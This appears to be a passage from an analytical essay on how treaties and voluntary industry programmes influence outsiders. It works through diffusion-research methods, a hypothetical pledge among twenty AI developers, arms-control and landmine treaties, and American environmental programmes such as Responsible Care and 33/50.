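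Spatial-lag models suit practices that vary by degree, such as a tax rate or the amount of testing. A spatial lag is a weighted average of what other organisations do. Gilardi calculates France's spatial lag for unemployment benefits in 2000 from three of its neighbours. Benefits replaced 65.6% of former wages in Germany, 45.2% in Italy and 77.2% in Switzerland, so the lag is their average, 62.7%. A regression then estimates how strongly each country's rate follows its lag, after allowing for the country's own politics and economy.

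The researcher has to choose the weights in advance, and a poor choice can hide diffusion or make it appear where there is none. The Swiss cantons of Ticino and Valais share a border but are unlikely to compete for each other's taxpayers, because only a mountain road connects them and it is closed for much of the year. Many people commute from Aargau to Zurich and could move between the two without changing jobs, so commuter numbers are better weights than shared borders for studying tax competition. Influence also runs in both directions. Germany may adjust its benefits in response to France's while France does the same, and Franzese and Hays find that an ordinary regression that ignores this usually overestimates diffusion. Leaving out the spatial lag leads to an underestimate, because the regression then attributes other countries' influence to domestic conditions. More advanced estimators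 handle the two-way influence better, but they don't correct for badly chosen weights.

An analyst can also compare outsiders that are more and less exposed to the agreement. Suppose outsiders that sell to the same customers as the parties fall from 80 to 64 on the harm index, while outsiders in a separate market fall from 80 to 76. The 12-point difference suggests an effect on the exposed group. If the agreement also caused the 4-point fall in the separate market, the comparison understates its effect on the exposed outsiders, which would be 16 points. The method needs outsiders that the agreement hardly reaches but that otherwise resemble the exposed ones. The two groups often differ in other ways, since companies that share customers with the parties also tend to share their regulators and bad publicity.

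Copied text can provide more direct evidence of diffusion. Gilardi cites Jason Sharman's research on blacklists of foreign tax havens, which some countries copied from others word for word. Venezuela's law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and to the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself by copying it, which no common shock would lead a country to do independently.

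Text comparison needs dated documents, including drafts and likely common sources. Two companies may have the same paragraph because both hired the same law firm. Most shared passages are also weaker evidence of copying than Venezuela's, because people writing about the same problem often need the same words. Even proven copying shows only where a policy's wording came from. The company may have decided to adopt a policy for other reasons and then looked for one to copy, or it may have copied the policy without adopting the practice.

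Researchers use process tracing to find out why an organisation acted, reconstructing the decision from documents and interviews. Kurt Weyland did this for Latin American countries that privatised their pensions after Chile. In Bolivia, a budget official heard a speech by the architect of the Chilean reform. In El Salvador, a consultant who had worked on Chile's reform arrived to help with a smaller project and put the Chilean model on the agenda. Both countries had much less contact with experts from Argentina and Colombia, which had also reformed their pensions. Weyland could therefore identify both that the two countries had been influenced from abroad and that the influence came from Chile.

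Process tracing can sometimes identify the mechanism too. Katja Biedenkopf studied how European environmental laws influenced American states. In Washington State, many of the people involved knew the European laws well, which suggests they learned from them. Californian policymakers wanted to lead other states by following Europe's example and paid less attention to the details, which looks more like emulation.

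The researcher needs access to internal records and to people who will talk candidly. Managers may prefer to remember a decision as their own idea, or may credit an agreement because it makes them look cooperative. They may also fail to notice that others influenced them, like the Californians surveyed about their energy use. A researcher who studies only organisations that the agreement seems to have influenced will overestimate how common such influence is. Gilardi recommends choosing cases that differ widely in exposure to possible sources of diffusion.

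### Twenty organisations and one history

Frontier AI has about twenty developers, and there is no second AI industry without pledges to compare them with. Many developers also read the same research, hire from the same universities and respond to the same governments, so they share many shocks and differ little in exposure.

Suppose ten of twenty developers sign a pledge, and five of the ten outsiders work closely with signatories. Later, five outsiders adopt the practice in the pledge. If close work made no difference, the chance that the adopters would be exactly the five that work closely with signatories would be 1 in 252. If just one of the five adopters does not work closely with signatories, the evidence is much weaker, because a pattern at least that strong would arise by chance about 10% of the time (26 in 252). Even if all five do, the pattern could have another explanation, such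 as that they are also the largest outsiders.

An analyst can therefore conclude little from statistics alone in such a field, but with twenty organisations can examine every case in detail. The useful observations are those the analyst would expect if outsiders had copied the parties but not if they had acted independently, or the reverse.

| Evidence | Favours diffusion | Counts against diffusion |
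|---|---|---|
| Timing | An outsider starts planning after it learns of the pledge or of a party's practice | It had approved a budget or hired staff for the practice earlier |
| Order of adoption | Outsiders with the closest ties to parties adopt first, even among companies of similar size | Isolated outsiders adopt just as early |
| Details | An outsider repeats arbitrary choices, unusual definitions or mistakes | Policies share only what the problem or the law requires, or all draw on an older source |
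| Internal records | Memos discuss a party's policy and propose matching it | Detailed memos give other reasons and never mention the parties or the pledge |
| Contacts | An employee who ran the practice at a party moves to an outsider and introduces it there | The people who introduced it had no contact with parties and didn't know their policies |
| Outside events | Adoption continues through periods without new laws or accidents | Most outsiders adopt within weeks of the same law or accident |
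| Reversals | Outsiders reconsider the practice after a party abandons it | They carry on and show no interest in the party's decision |

Shared arbitrary details, such as the same mistake, are among the best evidence for diffusion, because two companies are unlikely to arrive at them independently. A budget approved before the pledge is similarly strong evidence against diffusion, as long as the company had not been following the negotiations or copying an earlier adopter. The order of adoption is weaker evidence, since a company's ties may reflect its size or location. Records that don't mention the pledge are weak evidence unless they are detailed enough that someone would have mentioned it.

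Outsiders may also have copied parties without being influenced by the pledge. The evidence for the pledge's influence is stronger if an outsider copied a definition that first appeared in the pledge, or if the outsider's managers mention the pledge's deadline.

In such situations, Manski advises starting with what the data show without any assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time. This often gives a range instead of a single number. Suppose twelve of the twenty developers now follow a practice. Without assumptions, anywhere from none to all twenty might have followed it without the pledge, so the pledge's effect lies between +12 and −8 developers. If the pledge discouraged nobody from following the practice, the effect is between 0 and 12. Two developers followed the practice before anyone proposed the pledge, and if they would have continued anyway, the maximum falls to 10. Budgets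 show that four more had decided to adopt it independently, which lowers the maximum to 6. Memos and interviews show that three others adopted it because of the pledge and would not have done so otherwise, which raises the minimum to 3.

The pledge therefore changed the conduct of three to six developers. An analyst could narrow that range by interviewing the people who made the decision at each of the three companies in doubt.

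## Treaties that were broken, unratified or refused

Scholars or campaigners credit four agreements from the past century with large effects, even though each appears to have failed. Parties to the Kellogg-Briand Pact broke it within a few years. Communist governments signed the Helsinki Final Act and went on jailing dissidents. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In all four cases, some conduct later changed in the direction the agreement called for, but it is harder to establish that the agreement caused the change.

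### The Kellogg-Briand Pact and conquest

The parties to the 1928 pact renounced war as an instrument of national policy and agreed to settle their disputes peacefully. The pact set no penalties and created no enforcement body. According to The Atlantic's *When the World Outlawed War*, 15 countries signed it first and 47 joined later, together making up almost every state in the world at the time.

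Japan, one of the first 15 signatories, invaded Manchuria in 1931. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. According to History News Network, the pact is known as an abject failure because all but one of its signatories were at war with one another within little more than a decade.

Oona Hathaway, whose study of human rights treaties found so little benefit from ratification, defends this pact. In *The Internationalists* (2017), she and Scott Shapiro, a fellow Yale law professor, argue that it changed what a government could lawfully gain by fighting. Until 1928, a state that won a war could keep the land it took. They explain in Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked* that an army could still seize a city after the pact, but the aggressor no longer gained legal title to it. Other countries also gained a way to respond. Previously, a neutral country violated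 its neutrality if it imposed sanctions on one side of a war. Today, sanctions are the main alternative to war, as Waging Nonviolence (2018) notes.

Hathaway and Shapiro counted conquests of territory since 1816 to show that behaviour changed too. They found about one every ten months until 1928. Bunk's review of their book gives their rate for the past seven decades as one every four years, a fall of almost 80%. The risk to any single country fell further, because there are now several times as many countries.

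The timing is a problem for this argument, because the drop in conquests came only in 1948. War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law* points out that, by the book's own figures, there were 1.21 conquests a year from 1816 to 1928 and 1.15 a year over the next two decades. That is about 23 conquests in those 20 years, compared with about 24 at the old rate. By 1948 the victors of the Second World War had founded the United Nations, whose charter forbids the use of force against another state's territory, and the United States had nuclear weapons and troops in Europe and Japan. The New York Times' *When the Governments of the World Agreed to Banish War* (2018) also cites the spread of democracy and free trade, and American willingness to stop aggression such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

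Hathaway and Shapiro answer that the old order took two decades to dismantle, and that after 1945 the Allies made the defeated countries give up what they had conquered. But victors have always taken land back from the countries they beat, so conquests by the winning side are a better test. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and kept them after the war. The United States refused to recognise the annexation for half a century, and all three became independent again in 1991, though they owed this more to the collapse of the Soviet Union than to the American refusal.

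None of the rival explanations accounts for every case either. Nuclear weapons help explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but most pairs of neighbours have no nuclear weapons and still rarely take each other's land. American power explains more of these cases. According to *what's the difference?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal gives some of the credit to a norm against conquest combined with American enforcement of it after 1945, but she traces the norm to the Covenant of the League of Nations, which predates the pact.

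Critics also dispute the count of conquests. The political scientist Dan Altman objects, according to a post on Duck of Minerva, that the data omit failed attempts to seize territory. If governments attacked as often as before but lost more often, conquests would become rarer even though nobody had accepted a norm against them. *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* notes that the number of recognised states rose from 23 in 1816 to 45 in 1914, and that trade grew over the same century, so some of what the book attributes to the pact began long before it.

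Governments acted on the pact itself in a few documented cases. In January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told Japan that the United States would not recognise anything it achieved in China by means contrary to the pact. Japan kept Manchuria until it lost the war in 1945. Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1938, so the new rule against recognising conquests was not yet secure even among governments that had endorsed it. It was much more secure by October 2022, when 143 members of the UN General Assembly voted to reject Russia's claim to have annexed four Ukrainian regions and only five voted against. The 143 governments were defending the UN Charter rather than the pact, though, and many represented countries that did not exist in 1928.

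There is strong evidence that conquest lost its legal standing and, despite Altman's objection, fairly good evidence that it became rarer, but the evidence that the pact caused the decline is weak. The pact probably supplied an early version of a rule that other institutions later enforced, and nobody can say how differently those institutions would have written the rule without the pact.

### The Helsinki Final Act and the dissidents

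In 1975, 35 states from Europe and North America signed the Helsinki Final Act, which they deliberately made a political declaration rather than a binding treaty. It listed ten principles for relations between states, including non-interference in other countries' internal affairs and respect for human rights such as freedom of thought and conscience. The Soviet leaders wanted the act mainly because it accepted Europe's postwar borders, and they expected the principle of non-interference to protect them from complaints about the rest of it.

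At first they seemed to be right. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to report Soviet violations of the act. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp followed by five years of internal exile. The group disbanded in 1982, when only three of its members were still free in Moscow.

Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the act nevertheless contributed directly to the end of communism in Eastern Europe. In his account, it gave scattered opponents of the regimes a common platform and put human rights on the agenda of East-West diplomacy. The signatories had agreed to meet again to review progress, so dissidents could send evidence to a conference where Western diplomats would confront Eastern ones with it. American supporters of the dissidents set up Helsinki Watch in 1978, which grew into Human Rights Watch, one of the six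 organisations that later founded the campaign against landmines.

Thomas interviewed dozens of the officials and activists involved, and the documents support this part of his argument. The Moscow group named itself after the Helsinki accords. Charter 77, a petition that more than 240 Czechoslovaks signed in its first weeks, cited the Helsinki Final Act by name. A budget crisis or a shared dislike of censorship would not lead people in different countries to cite the same declaration.

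It is less clear that the dissidents needed the Final Act. Charter 77 also cited two United Nations human rights covenants that Czechoslovakia had ratified and that, unlike the Final Act, were legally binding. Soviet dissidents had been demanding since 1965 that their government obey its own constitution. Without the Final Act, dissidents would probably have cited other texts, but those texts did not come with a scheduled series of conferences and an audience of Western governments.

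The causal link between dissident groups and the fall of communism is weaker still. Solidarity, the Polish trade union that had around ten million members at its height, grew out of strikes after a rise in meat prices and drew heavily on the Catholic Church. Eastern bloc economies were stagnating. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev declined to send troops to save allied governments, as his predecessors had done in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Thomas can reply that Helsinki influenced the generation of Soviet officials who made that choice, but it was one influence among many.

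The collapse of communist rule in two countries that had not signed at Helsinki also counts somewhat against a large effect. Albania refused to attend the conference, and Mongolia, being in Asia, had no part in it, yet the communist parties of both countries gave up their monopoly on power in 1990. Perhaps Albanians and Mongolians were copying their neighbours, in which case Helsinki may have influenced them indirectly.

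Thomas therefore has strong evidence that a declaration changed what dissidents and Western diplomats did, even though its signatories ignored it. The declaration plausibly helped to end communism, but nobody has a good way of estimating by how much.

### A test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bars its parties from exploding nuclear devices for military or civilian purposes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of them have not. Newsday's list of the nine includes the United States,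 China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

According to Morning Star, states had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, or about 40 a year since 1945, by the time the treaty opened for signature. There have been ten confirmed tests in the 30 years since. India and Pakistan conducted two each and North Korea six, and none of the three had signed.

| State | Last confirmed test | Position on the treaty |
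|---|---|---|
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1990 | Ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | Signed only |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | Signed only |
| India | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |

The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* credits the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty with reinforcing a powerful norm against testing, even though the treaty is not in force. The treaty has also made tests harder to hide, as Kommersant reports that more than 90% of its planned network of 337 monitoring facilities is operating. A government that tests can therefore expect other countries to find out and object.

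The dates in the table show the main problem with this claim. All five of the older nuclear powers stopped testing before the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States stopped at least four years before. They had other reasons to stop, since the cold war was over and the United States, after more than 1,000 tests, could simulate explosions on computers instead.

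China is stronger evidence that the treaty had an effect. It had tested only about 45 times, so it gave up more by stopping, and it stopped two months before it signed. France also finished a last series of tests while negotiators were completing the text. Both countries seem to have hurried to finish testing before the ban, which suggests they expected it to bind them.

India and Pakistan have not signed the test-ban treaty, but both announced moratoriums after their nuclear tests in May 1998 and have kept them. Emulation is one possible explanation, but pressure is at least as likely. The United States and others imposed sanctions on both countries after the tests, and India repeated its promise not to test in 2008, while it was seeking access to the international trade in nuclear fuel. The treaty may have mattered by defining the conduct that other governments punished and rewarded. North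 Korea kept testing despite much harsher sanctions.

The halt in nuclear testing came under open threat in 2025. The European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) reports that President Trump said on 30 October that he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly testing a weapon on 22 June 2020 in an underground cavity that muffled the blast. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, China called the charge a pretext for American tests.

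Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring network, said it had detected nothing on that date that looked like a nuclear test, KION reported. This does not rule out a test, because muffling makes detection much less reliable. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, adds that no other government had confirmed the charge. If the charge is true, the halt on large explosions has survived, but China has been breaking the treaty's rule while claiming to follow it.

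By November 2026 the United States had announced no test explosion since Trump's statement. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Russia says it will refrain from testing as long as the United States and others do. Each government thus presents testing only as a response to others. This is good evidence that a norm against testing exists, since nobody claims an unconditional right to test, but such a norm could disappear quickly. If one power tests, the others will have an excuse to follow, and Floyd expects them to use it.

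Russia has shown that formal participation can matter little. In Черненко's Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Floyd says that Russia still operates the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. Russia finished the last of them in December 2023, just after revoking its ratification.

The halt in testing began without the treaty, but the treaty probably helped to bring in France and China and has made the halt easier to police. The monitoring network is the treaty's clearest effect, because governments would hardly have built 300 stations without a written ban to monitor.

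### Landmines outside the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. A party must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though it can ask for more time to clear the land. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 166 parties and 31 states outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China and India.

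Compliance among the parties is mixed. Ninety-four of them have destroyed more than 55 million mines, while Greece and Ukraine missed deadlines in 2008 and 2010 and still hold stocks. Clearance is slow, and 26 of the 32 parties that still have clearance deadlines have been at work for at least 20 years.

The larger claim concerns the states that refused to join. The political scientist Richard Price argued in 1998 that campaigners had linked mines to older rules against indiscriminate weapons, and so put the burden on governments to justify using them. Adam Bower, in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), argues that the treaty changed expectations even for the large military powers that stayed out. The campaign's 2025 survey shows what those outsiders were doing:

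| Conduct | Reported among the 31 outsiders |
|---|---|
| Use, mid-2024 to October 2025 | Russia and Myanmar extensively; Iran and North Korea along their borders |
| Production | India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear active; eight others have not ruled it out |
| Transfer | The United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024; Iran advertised mines for export |

The United States, Israel and Egypt used to make antipersonnel mines and never joined the treaty, but none is on the 2025 list of producers. The United States long followed much of the treaty. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992 and exported none for 32 years. In 2022 President Biden promised not to export them, and not to help anyone do what the treaty forbids except in connection with Korea. In 2024 he sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

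The treaty can't have stopped American exports, because they ended before negotiators finished it in 1997. The campaign probably didn't stop them either, since its six founding organisations launched it in the same month as the moratorium. At most, the treaty helped keep an existing policy in place. Many other outsiders were not fighting wars in which they would have used mines, so their restraint is weak evidence that the treaty influenced them. The four governments that used mines despite the ban were at war or had a hostile border.

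Armies may also have lost interest in mines for military reasons. In January 2024 Latvia's military commander said that more modern weapons could achieve the same or a stronger effect, that mines do not work well against armoured units, and that soldiers have to watch a minefield around the clock. If most generals think this, armies lose little by giving up mines, and the treaty requires less change in their behaviour than its text suggests.

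### The first withdrawals

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Finland followed in April. These five countries were the first parties to withdraw. The Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

Only three months before the ministers' statement, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that they did not consider mines a critical capability. The campaign, which opposes the withdrawals, quotes these assessments as evidence that the governments had no military need for mines. But military assessments can change. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency FOI,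 attributes the decision partly to politics in the United States and Finland, and above all to new assessments of Russian tactics based on the war in Ukraine.

Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and five of them left the Mine Ban Treaty. The sixth, Norway, stayed and criticised the withdrawals, so a Russian border did not make leaving inevitable. No party far from Russia left. This pattern suggests that the norm held while mines seemed unimportant but was too weak in most of these countries to survive once mines seemed useful. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the governments that left had not internalised the norm, because they still treated following it as a choice.

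Poland intends to acquire 14.7 million mines, which would give it one of the biggest stockpiles in the world, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), citing the campaign's 2026 survey, reports that Polish officials have also talked of exporting mines to allies. Finland wants one million mines for about €100 million, with domestic production by 2028, according to the Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*.

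These plans weaken the sceptical argument that the treaty only screened for countries that did not want mines. Finland joined in 2012, destroyed its stockpile and is now paying to replace it. Without the treaty it would probably have kept its mines, so the treaty probably did affect what Finland did from 2012 to 2026, even though Finland has since reversed course.

The treaty also continues to constrain the countries that left. Finland can look for foreign suppliers, but many of its defence partners are still parties and are barred from producing or transferring mines. FOI expects particular trouble between Finland and Sweden, whose forces work closely together, because Sweden interprets the treaty strictly. This constraint may weaken if the former parties begin to supply one another. A Finnish colonel told the Helsinki Times' source that the Baltic countries and Poland might want to buy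 Finnish mines.

Ukraine is a harder case for the norm, because the treaty does not let a party withdraw during a war. In July 2025, when Russia had been laying mines across Ukraine for more than three years, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not permit either. The National reports that Ukraine has been using and producing antipersonnel mines, including some that it 3D-prints and drops from drones. Ukraine gave a legal justification for the suspension, a "fundamental change of circumstances", which suggests that it expected other governments to care about the rule.

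Those governments did not object very strongly. At least 22 parties expressed concern about the five withdrawals, as did the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross, but the campaign called the public reaction "relatively muted". The United States also moved further from the ban. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports that the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmines in 2025, and that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines.

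The withdrawals had not set off a wider collapse by November 2026. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 162 parties and 35 states outside the treaty. The number of parties is the 2025 figure minus the five that left, plus Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. Poland and Finland have announced that they will make mines, but this is a smaller step than laying them. Polish officials say they would deploy theirs on the eastern border if a threat arose.

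There is good evidence that the treaty changed its parties' conduct, and Finland's rebuilt stockpile strengthens it. The evidence that it changed outsiders' conduct is moderate for production and exports and weak for use in war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty.

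## Voluntary environmental programmes in industry

Researchers who study treaties often have few countries to compare and disputed records of what those countries did. The data on American factories are much better. Since 1987, factories that handle large amounts of certain toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members over many years. Many of these comparisons show members doing no better than non-members, but the programmes may still have had an effect.

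### Responsible Care before outside audits

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies chose their own targets, and a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes but had never done so. A board member called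 its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish one another.

Some economists would expect a voluntary programme without penalties to fail, because polluting companies could join to improve their image and members could adopt the codes on paper without carrying them out. Other scholars think such a programme can still succeed, because executives embarrass laggards at meetings and engineers exchange advice.

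King and Lenox tested these views on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the factories. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

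Firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990, members improved more slowly than outsiders by this relative measure, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. That second test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the founding members. King and Lenox found no evidence in either test that membership made firms improve faster.

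Screening could have distorted these results in either direction. Firms might have joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, or because they had already planned large cuts. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with a given plant. For example, if Dow Chemical faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, the company becomes more likely to join. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to pollution there.

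The data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. That increase equals almost four years of cuts at the average plant's rate of 4% a year.

The size of that effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger with 2,735 plants, found no average effect in most of its models and an increase of 7–9% in a few. It also reports that members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The unfavourable result therefore comes from the statistical adjustments. These may well be right, since dirtier plants have more easy cuts to make, but relying on them makes the 15.9% estimate less certain than it appears on its own.

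### Responsible Care after outside audits

The association announced an overhaul of Responsible Care in 2002. By then, laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Companies outside the programme had to carry out those activities too, so the law had spread much of what the programme called for. The figures do not show whether the programme influenced the law.

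Under the new rules, every member had to pass an audit by an independent firm by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

The audits do not seem to have reduced pollution. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared how members' and outsiders' emissions changed once certification became mandatory, and found no discernible effect on average. A likely reason is that auditors certified management systems, checking whether a company had a process for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. A company can have an excellent process and still have high emissions. The result is evidence against this kind of audit, but we can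 infer little from it about audits that measure pollution and require companies to meet a limit.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The 33/50 programme, named after these targets, offered publicity and technical help. Sam and Innes (2004) quote the EPA's statement that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that inspectors would neither go easier on companies that joined nor pay extra attention to those that didn't. Only a small percentage of firms in any industry joined, but Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* notes that those firms were responsible for a large share of toxic emissions.

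Releases of the 17 chemicals halved a year ahead of schedule. This is weak evidence that the programme worked, because reductions were counted from 1988, three years before it existed. Governments were also already phasing out two of the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol because they damage the ozone layer.

Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical firms from 1991 to 1993 and found that, after allowing for firms' reasons for joining, participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases. According to Innes and Sam (2008), Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that this kind of effect vanishes once a researcher accounts for changes over time. Releases were already falling across industry when the programme started, so a firm's releases would be lower after it joined than before even if it had ignored the programme. A researcher whose model doesn't allow for each year separately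 can mistake that general decline for an effect of joining.

The dispute continued after researchers obtained records of which factories had taken part, not just which parent companies had signed. Bi and Khanna (2012) studied releases from 1988 to 1995 and concluded that the programme had been effective. Vidovic and Khanna, in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, concluded that it had not. They compared participating and non-participating factories only among those whose parent companies had committed to the programme. This removes many differences between companies, but it could also hide an effect. If a company learned to use less solvent at a participating factory and then did the same at its other factories, releases would fall at both.

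Innes and Sam are among those who think the programme reduced releases. They also found that participants later had fewer inspections, despite the EPA's official position. Inspectors who spend less time on participants have more time for other companies, so the programme may have put pressure on those that never joined.

### Early and late members of Climate Challenge

The US Department of Energy and representatives of the electric utilities ran the Climate Challenge programme from 1995 to 2000 to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Utilities also had a political motive, since a visible voluntary effort might influence future regulation. All utilities could benefit from that influence, even if they made no effort themselves.

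Delmas and Montes Sancho (2010) found that utilities that joined early were more likely to cooperate in substance, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. They attribute this to the different pressures the two groups faced.

A single average for all members would hide this difference. Suppose ten utilities start a programme and cut their emissions by 8%, while outsiders cut theirs by 4%. Ten more utilities then join for the publicity and cut nothing. The members' average falls to 4%, the same as the outsiders', and an evaluator might conclude that the programme stopped working even though the founders are all still cutting as much as before.

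Investors show a similar pattern in Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses large companies to reduce emissions. Hastreiter (2024), in *Can investor coalitions regulate corporate climate action*, cites research by Zink finding that early members supported more climate-related shareholder proposals than late joiners or investors outside the coalition. Hastreiter cautions that none of the studies he cites establishes a causal link. Early members may have cared more about the climate before joining, and the same could be true of the utilities.

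### When outsiders learn from members

The EPA's 33/50 and Climate Challenge are what economists call public voluntary programmes, in which a government offers companies publicity and technical help for reaching environmental goals. In *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, Lyon and Maxwell (2007) accept that much of the evidence shows little effect on participants, but they think it would be too hasty to abolish the programmes on that basis.

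Their first reason is that governments use these programmes as modest subsidies when political opposition makes stronger regulation impossible, so abolishing a programme would not bring in a stricter law.

Their second reason is that much of what the programmes provide is information, such as a cheaper way to treat waste. A government that wants less pollution has good reason to share that information with non-participants, and participants have little reason to keep it secret unless it gives them an advantage over their competitors. So the information spreads to non-participants, who also begin to pollute less. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that even when a programme succeeds, it may be impossible to detect a difference between participants and non-participants after the early phases.

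Suppose that half the companies in an industry join such a programme, and that pollution would have stayed at 100 without it.

| | At launch | Year 2 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' pollution | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Outsiders' pollution | 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Difference between the groups | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Reduction across the industry | 0 | 12.5 | 30 |

An evaluator who arrives in year 5 finds no difference, just when the programme is having its largest effect.

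A useless programme also produces no difference between members and outsiders, so the argument needs separate evidence that the programme reached outsiders. It would help if the gap opened early and then closed, as in the table, or if outsiders improved faster than their earlier trend predicts. The evidence would be stronger if the outsiders with the most contact with the programme improved most.

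Responsible Care offers some of this evidence. King and Lenox split their data at 1990 and found that outsiders improved faster after the programme began, while members continued at about their old pace. They suggest that the programme may have helped outsiders more than members, perhaps because it led the public and activists to focus on companies that had not joined. In Lyon and Maxwell's argument, by contrast, members learn something first and outsiders pick it up later. But if Responsible Care's members learned nothing that changed their pace, they had little to pass on. A simpler possible explanation is that Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act's controls on toxic air pollution in 1990. Those controls covered members too, but may have required more new work from outsiders.

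If the programme did make outsiders cleaner, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's estimate is harder to interpret, because their 15.9% is a difference between members' and outsiders' plants and would partly reflect progress outside the programme. To account for firms' reasons for joining, they also used the level of participation in each plant's part of the industry. This works only if other companies' membership does not directly affect a plant's pollution, but Lyon and Maxwell describe such an effect.

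A later EPA programme, the Coal Combustion Products Partnership, comes closer to a proper test. It began in 2001 to promote the reuse of ash from coal-fired power stations, for example in concrete. Information was especially likely to spread in this programme because the EPA put its case studies online for everyone, and ash disposal is such a small part of a power station's costs that companies gain little from secrecy. Both producers and buyers of ash could join.

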